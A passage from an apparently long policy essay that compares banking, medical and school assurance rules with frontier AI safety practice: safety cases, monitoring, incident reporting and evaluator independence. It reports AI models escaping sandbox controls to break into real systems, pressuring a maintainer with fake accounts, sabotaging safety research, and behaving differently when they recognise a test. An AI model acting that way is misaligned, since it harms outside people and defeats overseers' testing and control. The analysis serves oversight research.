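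The Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor exams. In banking, they include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A tutor that marks work and uses the marks to choose the next exercise would therefore count, but a tutor that only explains algebra, or an assistant that describes funds to savers, probably would not. A medical assistant counts if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess under EU law. These boundaries are still uncertain. The European Commission's guidelines on them were due by 2 February under the Act, but were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

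Most of the duties for high-risk systems concern accuracy or the oversight of errors. The companies that provide these systems must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance and declare their accuracy. They must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but this duty would probably not cover a risk that involves only a fund's yearly charge.

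Two duties come closer to addressing the system's aim. A provider must document "what the system is designed to optimise for", its main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also address assumptions about what the data measure and represent. The 2011 bank guidance similarly called for developers to justify stand-in data.

Both duties have gaps. The provider states what the system optimises for in a technical file for the authorities, but the Act does not list this statement among the instructions that a school or bank must receive. For education and credit systems, the provider generally checks the file itself. The duty on data covers training, validation and testing sets but does not mention the documents that an assistant searches after launch, so it might not cover the tilted corpus.

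The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. They will apply to education and credit systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause, and the ban on manipulation remains in force.

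A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For other assistants, the exemption will depend largely on whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change.

### Does a good purpose statement make value requirements unnecessary?

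A sceptic who blames such failures on badly written specifications could object that accuracy already includes values if somebody states the purpose well. Recommending the 1.5% fund would then count as a wrong answer, and separate rules about values would add work without adding protection.

A better purpose statement can turn an accuracy requirement into one about the system's aims. But in all these regimes, the organisation being tested writes that statement. The vendor states the intended use of medical software, the bank sets its model's objective, the school supplier describes its product's purpose, and the provider defines the intended purpose under the AI Act. A vendor that has taken a drug maker's money can write "summarises the evidence in its document collection" and fully meet that purpose.

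Testing a system against its purpose cannot show that the purpose is wrong. Conduct rules can address this because regulators, not the banks, decided that customers' interests count. It therefore matters most whether the organisation under test sets its own standard or has to meet someone else's. A regulator could write part of the purpose itself, for instance by requiring any assistant for savers to compare every fund they can buy.

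### Can anyone measure a value requirement?

A more practical objection is that nobody can measure an assistant's values, so requirements about them only produce paperwork. Some evidence supports this. The ONC dropped its labels partly because clinicians rarely opened them. England's standards use phrases such as "genuine learner attempt", and AIEOU has asked for examples of what the standards mean in practice.

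But researchers have already measured the effects of some wrong aims, as with drug advertisements and the plain chatbot in Turkey. Each result measures one effect of one suspected aim, rather than values in general. A regulator could require such a figure as easily as an error rate.

Accuracy requirements can be just as vague. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and neither England's standards nor the FDA's four criteria set a minimum. Vague wording lets a supplier judge its own compliance, whether the rule concerns a system's accuracy or its aims.

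The objection is therefore strongest against requirements that specify no comparison, such as England's rule against flattery. The department could fix that rule by requiring suppliers to run the test with the proud pupil's essay, have teachers rate the praise without knowing which version they were reading, and publish the difference in ratings.

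## What can alignment research take from these regimes, and where does the transfer fail?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also have to show that their systems pursue the right aim. They already have counterparts to most of the practices of banks, hospitals and schools, and tightened several of their own after two accidents in July 2026.

In one accident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's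 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, though AISI says no harm resulted. The models in both accidents were good at hacking and used the skill on people outside the test, so neither accident was an accuracy failure.

### A written purpose

A bank writes down what each model is for, and frontier developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both documents cover whose instructions the model should follow when the developer, a business customer and a user disagree, and both tell the model not to flatter people. They deal with aims more directly than a bank's statement of purpose usually does.

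A document that has to cover tutoring, medicine and hacking exercises is also harder to test, because it leaves much more to the model's judgement. By contrast, a bank's validators can turn a purpose such as "answers clerks' questions about lending rules" into 300 test questions.

AISI's accident illustrates the gap. The testers had not told the models to avoid social engineering (tricking or pressuring people), because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. Cyber Daily also reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks, which left them with no apparent solution and pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches.

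Developers and testers could record permitted uses separately for each application, as the bank does. For a hacking exercise, the record would specify which machines the model may access, whom it may contact, and what it should do if the task turns out to be impossible. The model might still ignore these limits, but a monitor could check its actions against the record.

### Effective challenge

The 2011 bank guidance set three criteria for judging critics, which were incentives, competence and influence. Frontier AI has competent critics. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face accident. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, each published a report.

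Influence is harder to establish. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. By contrast, a bank's validators were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use themselves.

A dispute in October raised the question of whether critics at OpenAI are secure in their jobs. The company fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing,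 that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

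The published accounts don't settle who is right. A company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an evaluator's contact inside the company has to handle many secrets. But a colleague who takes over that job can't tell from OpenAI's public explanation what would get them dismissed too. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may share with an evaluator, and by having someone outside the management line review any dismissal of the evaluator's contact.

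The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing METR's work, but OpenAI has not ended it. In November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, outside groups that work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. This arrangement gives the assessors more access than most bank validators get to a vendor's model. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation, whereas a bank cannot turn away a federal examiner. The best test of their influence will be to look for cases where the company changed or withheld a model because of what a critic found, as bank regulators suggested in 2011.

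### Tiers based on consequences

US bank examiners may rate a simple program that can start payments as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. Frontier developers usually sort models by dangerous capability instead. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development if the model could reach "Critical". On 1 September it put a model, Astra, in the Critical tier for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

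A capability tier measures what a model could do without considering what it is allowed to do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is further from the examiners' approach because its thresholds measure the size of the training run and the developer. According to TensorFeed's summary, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

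OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, comes closer to the bank examiners' method because it also considers access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model starts in an isolated research environment, then goes to staff for everyday work, and finally to the public. Once staff use it, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, even though the model itself may not have changed.

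Alignment researchers should be more cautious about how large a harm must be before such systems count it. OpenAI's framework for complying with California and EU rules defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The $585,000 that the search setting cost savers in a year would be far below this threshold. Such a high threshold may be reasonable in rules about catastrophes, but it leaves slow, widespread harms to other rules.

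### Retesting after each change

Banks should retest an assistant whenever its language model changes, and frontier developers have at least as much reason to do so. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, while newer Anthropic models make such attacks less often than Mythos 5. A developer therefore cannot assume that the next version will behave better or worse than the last.

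In April, AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, found that these policies typically call for evaluation during training, before release and afterwards. OpenAI reruns recorded coding sessions with a new model to see how its behaviour differs, much as a bank reruns questions that the old version answered correctly. The practice transfers well, but a developer has to decide what counts as a change, because a model in training changes continuously, whereas a bank might receive a new model every few months.

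### Monitoring and outcomes analysis

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this process found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

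A bank would rarely search this thoroughly, but the scan's success on all four known incidents is weak evidence about how many unknown ones it missed. A scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the scan. It could get a better estimate by planting a few hundred artificial incidents of different kinds and counting how many the scan finds.

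Monitoring also lacks the advance prediction that makes outcomes analysis a test, so developers can only explain its results afterwards. Suppose a developer forecast before release that a model would exceed its permissions in one session in 10,000. Over a million sessions, the developer should expect 100 cases, with a standard deviation of about 10 if sessions are independent. A count of 160 would then mean that the pre-release tests were misleading, even if none of the cases did any damage.

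Detection is useful only if someone acts on it. On 20 September, a configuration fault let an OpenAI model in training reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would not have shortened the wait for a decision, so the company now also stops jobs automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

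### Reporting incidents

Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

California's law goes further than the medical rules in one respect. Most of its categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. A medical device maker has no comparable duty to report that its software seems to be pursuing the wrong aim.

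The category is narrow, though, because it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception and covers only deception of the developer. In AISI's accident the model deceived a software maintainer, so the accident probably would not have qualified. AISI published its *Incident Report* anyway, a week after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. OpenAI's own policy is also broader than the law. OpenAI investigates failures whether or not they cause harm, and any employee can propose disclosing one, but its Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree. An aviation-style body outside the companies, to which staff could report directly, would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company decides whether to disclose its own failures.

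### Bans that can be tested

Under England's school standards, suppliers' AI products should not give full solutions by default, and a teacher can check this in an afternoon. Some rules for frontier models are equally specific. For example, AISI's RealityTest checks in five languages whether systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

"Respect the user's wishes" is too vague for such a test. A developer could make part of it testable by writing "do not contact anyone outside the listed addresses" and running tasks in which contacting someone else would help. Developers can tune a model to a known test, as they can to an automated judge, so an outside evaluator needs tests that the developer has never seen.

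### An approval file and a safety case

A bank's approval file collects the validators' evidence and records a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The two may contain the same test results, but a safety case also has to explain why those results justify the decision.

The table below shows how a safety case might divide the claim that OpenAI's staff can safely use a new model outside its isolated environment. The figures in the first two rows are invented.

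| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to get around a restriction | One attempt in 10,000 replayed sessions | The model may behave differently in a replay |
| Monitors notice when it does | They caught 95% of planted attempts | Real attempts may be harder to notice |
| Staff can stop it before it does serious damage | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | A person may take hours to give the order |

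Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.0001 × 0.05, or five unnoticed attempts per million sessions. This assumes that the model is no more likely to make an attempt when the monitor would miss it. An approval file could report the two figures separately without anyone stating that assumption. A safety case should state it so that critics can challenge it.

OpenAI's September guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow. The November account introduces safety cases as part of a system with four layers of protection: the model's alignment, its isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and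 actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to a new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release if the evidence falls short. A bank's file has no comparable explicit statement of which protections the bank relies on and when.

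Engineers with long experience of safety cases are less impressed by how AI researchers have adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that most frontier safety cases start too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead rest on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. OpenAI's later documents partly address this criticism, since they cover training as well as release.

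Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may stop gathering evidence once it has enough to win the argument. One proposed remedy is a separate "risk case" that argues the opposite, but Feakins and colleagues point out that safety authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. Developers could instead borrow a method from banks that takes less work, and hand the safety case to validators whose pay and reputation depend on finding its faults.

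### When nobody has the answer key

Many bank and hospital tests assume that someone knows the right answer, but often no one does for the work people now give frontier models. No answer key exists for a new research plan or a month of changes to a large program, and two experts may disagree about whether either is good.

Paired tests avoid part of the problem, as they did for drug advertisements. An evaluator can change who would profit from a research plan and see whether the model's recommendation changes, without knowing which plan is best. An evaluator can also check the record to see whether the model broke a rule about conduct, such as by contacting someone outside its permitted list, even when the model's work is hard to judge.

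Validation also assumes that the validator understands the task at least as well as the system does. An underwriter can tell whether an answer about mortgages is wrong, but few people could have followed the work of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set on the Navier–Stokes problem. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof line by line even if no person could have found it, but most work has no such checker. Developers increasingly use another model instead, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and that model may miss the same errors as the one it reviews.

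Reading the model's reasoning helps less than one might hope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI accident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A hurried reviewer could accept those justifications, just as physicians accepted citations that did not settle the question.

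### When the past is a poor guide

A loan model's record is informative as long as next year's borrowers resemble last year's, and banks know that a recession can change that. Frontier models' past records become outdated more often, because developers keep changing what the models can do and what they have access to. AISI found that even raising an agent's compute limit in a test changes its measured ability. A year of safe answers in a chat window is therefore little evidence of how a model will behave when it has a company's passwords.

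Few organisations have tested more models than AISI, yet it said the behaviour in its July tests reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate", according to Cyber Daily. Banks respond to this kind of uncertainty by limiting exposure, such as by approving a model for small loans first. Developers can do the same by granting access in steps and returning to the previous step when the model does something unexpected. OpenAI's stages work roughly like this, though there are only three for such a large change in access.

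### When the model recognises the test

A frontier model can recognize that it is being tested and may act differently when it does, a problem that doesn't arise in validating a credit score. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI replayed its accident with newer Claude models, they attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better training or from recognition of the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Only better training would give users a reason to expect the same improvement in real work.

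A clean test result can be much weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. 300 clean tests normally rule out failure rates above roughly 1%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and 30 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, so nobody can apply this correction with confidence. A model's statements about being tested are only a rough guide to whether it recognised the test or whether that changed its behaviour.

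A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated might attack someone it would have left alone in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. This advice is sound because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people, and they found similar results in models from other companies. If a model believes it is in a simulation whenever that would permit what it was about to do, it could harm real people when the belief is wrong.

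One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Such scenarios will probably have to be updated constantly as models improve. In another AISI experiment in April, an agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

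The other response is to monitor real use, where there is no test to detect. Car regulators learned this in 2015, when it became public that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference. For AI models, monitoring after release may provide the only evidence unaffected by test detection, as long as the models do not also change their behaviour in response to signs of monitoring.

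### Should alignment borrow from these sectors at all?

The argument for borrowing is that finance, medicine and engineering have already made many of the mistakes that AI developers are about to make. Harker, the former Federal Reserve official, thinks bank examiners' existing tools suit AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, using a method familiar from nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues accept the argument but add that a method's record in nuclear power counts in its favour only if AI developers adopt the method itself and not just its name.

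Critics of regulation in these sectors call it slow, with evidence. The 2011 bank guidance lasted fifteen years, and its replacement left out generative AI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was out of date by August 2026, when the company began rewriting it. Any rule requiring particular tests would have gone out of date just as fast, but effective challenge and retesting don't depend on a particular test. The FDA's advance agreements on changes also let a maker update a device without a new application each time. Developers can tolerate some delay, too. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October.

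Others object that formal assurance turns into box-ticking. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where a document only confirms an earlier decision. The hospital labels that few clinicians opened are an example. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case avoids this if the risk analysis comes first and shapes the design. A developer could show this by publishing what it changed because of the analysis. If the analysis changes nothing in one model after another, the critics are probably right.

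Industry capture is the hardest objection to answer. Practice Fusion let a drug maker help design medical advice, and executives of a school supplier helped write standards that their company then declared it met. Frontier AI is even more vulnerable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. In its policy proposals, OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, and says it wants to develop further standards with other developers. A company that helps decide who qualifies as an auditor has an interest in the decision, though OpenAI's support may be sincere, and rules written without the companies could easily miss how the technology works. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between the company and the assessor. These measures reduce the problem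 but don't remove it while the company also chooses the assessors.

### What hospitals, banks and schools could take in return

AI safety researchers can now test behaviour on a scale that no hospital pharmacist could match. In an automated behavioural audit, one model plays the user through thousands of conversations, another scores the transcripts, and people check a sample. A hospital could have the simulated doctor vary the patient's age, kidney function and medical history, and count how often the assistant lists the sponsor's blood thinner first when the guideline treats two drugs as equal. The hospital would need to correct for the scoring model's errors, and simulated doctors may ask tidier questions than real ones. But it could repeat the audit overnight after every update. AISI has released Transect, free software for following what an agent did in such tests.

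Tests for sycophancy would be even easier to adopt. *Ask Don't Tell*, which AISI published in April, found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. A hospital could put each case to its assistant twice, once as "Which blood thinner should this patient start?" and once as "I'm starting this patient on drug A, which seems right." If the recommendations differ, the hospital should fix the assistant, and until then it can tell doctors to ask for advice before giving their own view.

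Banks could copy Anthropic's two-stage search of its records. Compliance staff usually read a small sample of an assistant's answers, and each looks fine by itself. A simple program could instead check every conversation and flag those where the assistant recommended one of the bank's own funds and the prompt included no outside funds. A model or a person would then review the flagged conversations. In the savings example, the program would flag far more conversations than chance could explain, even if nobody had suspected the search setting.
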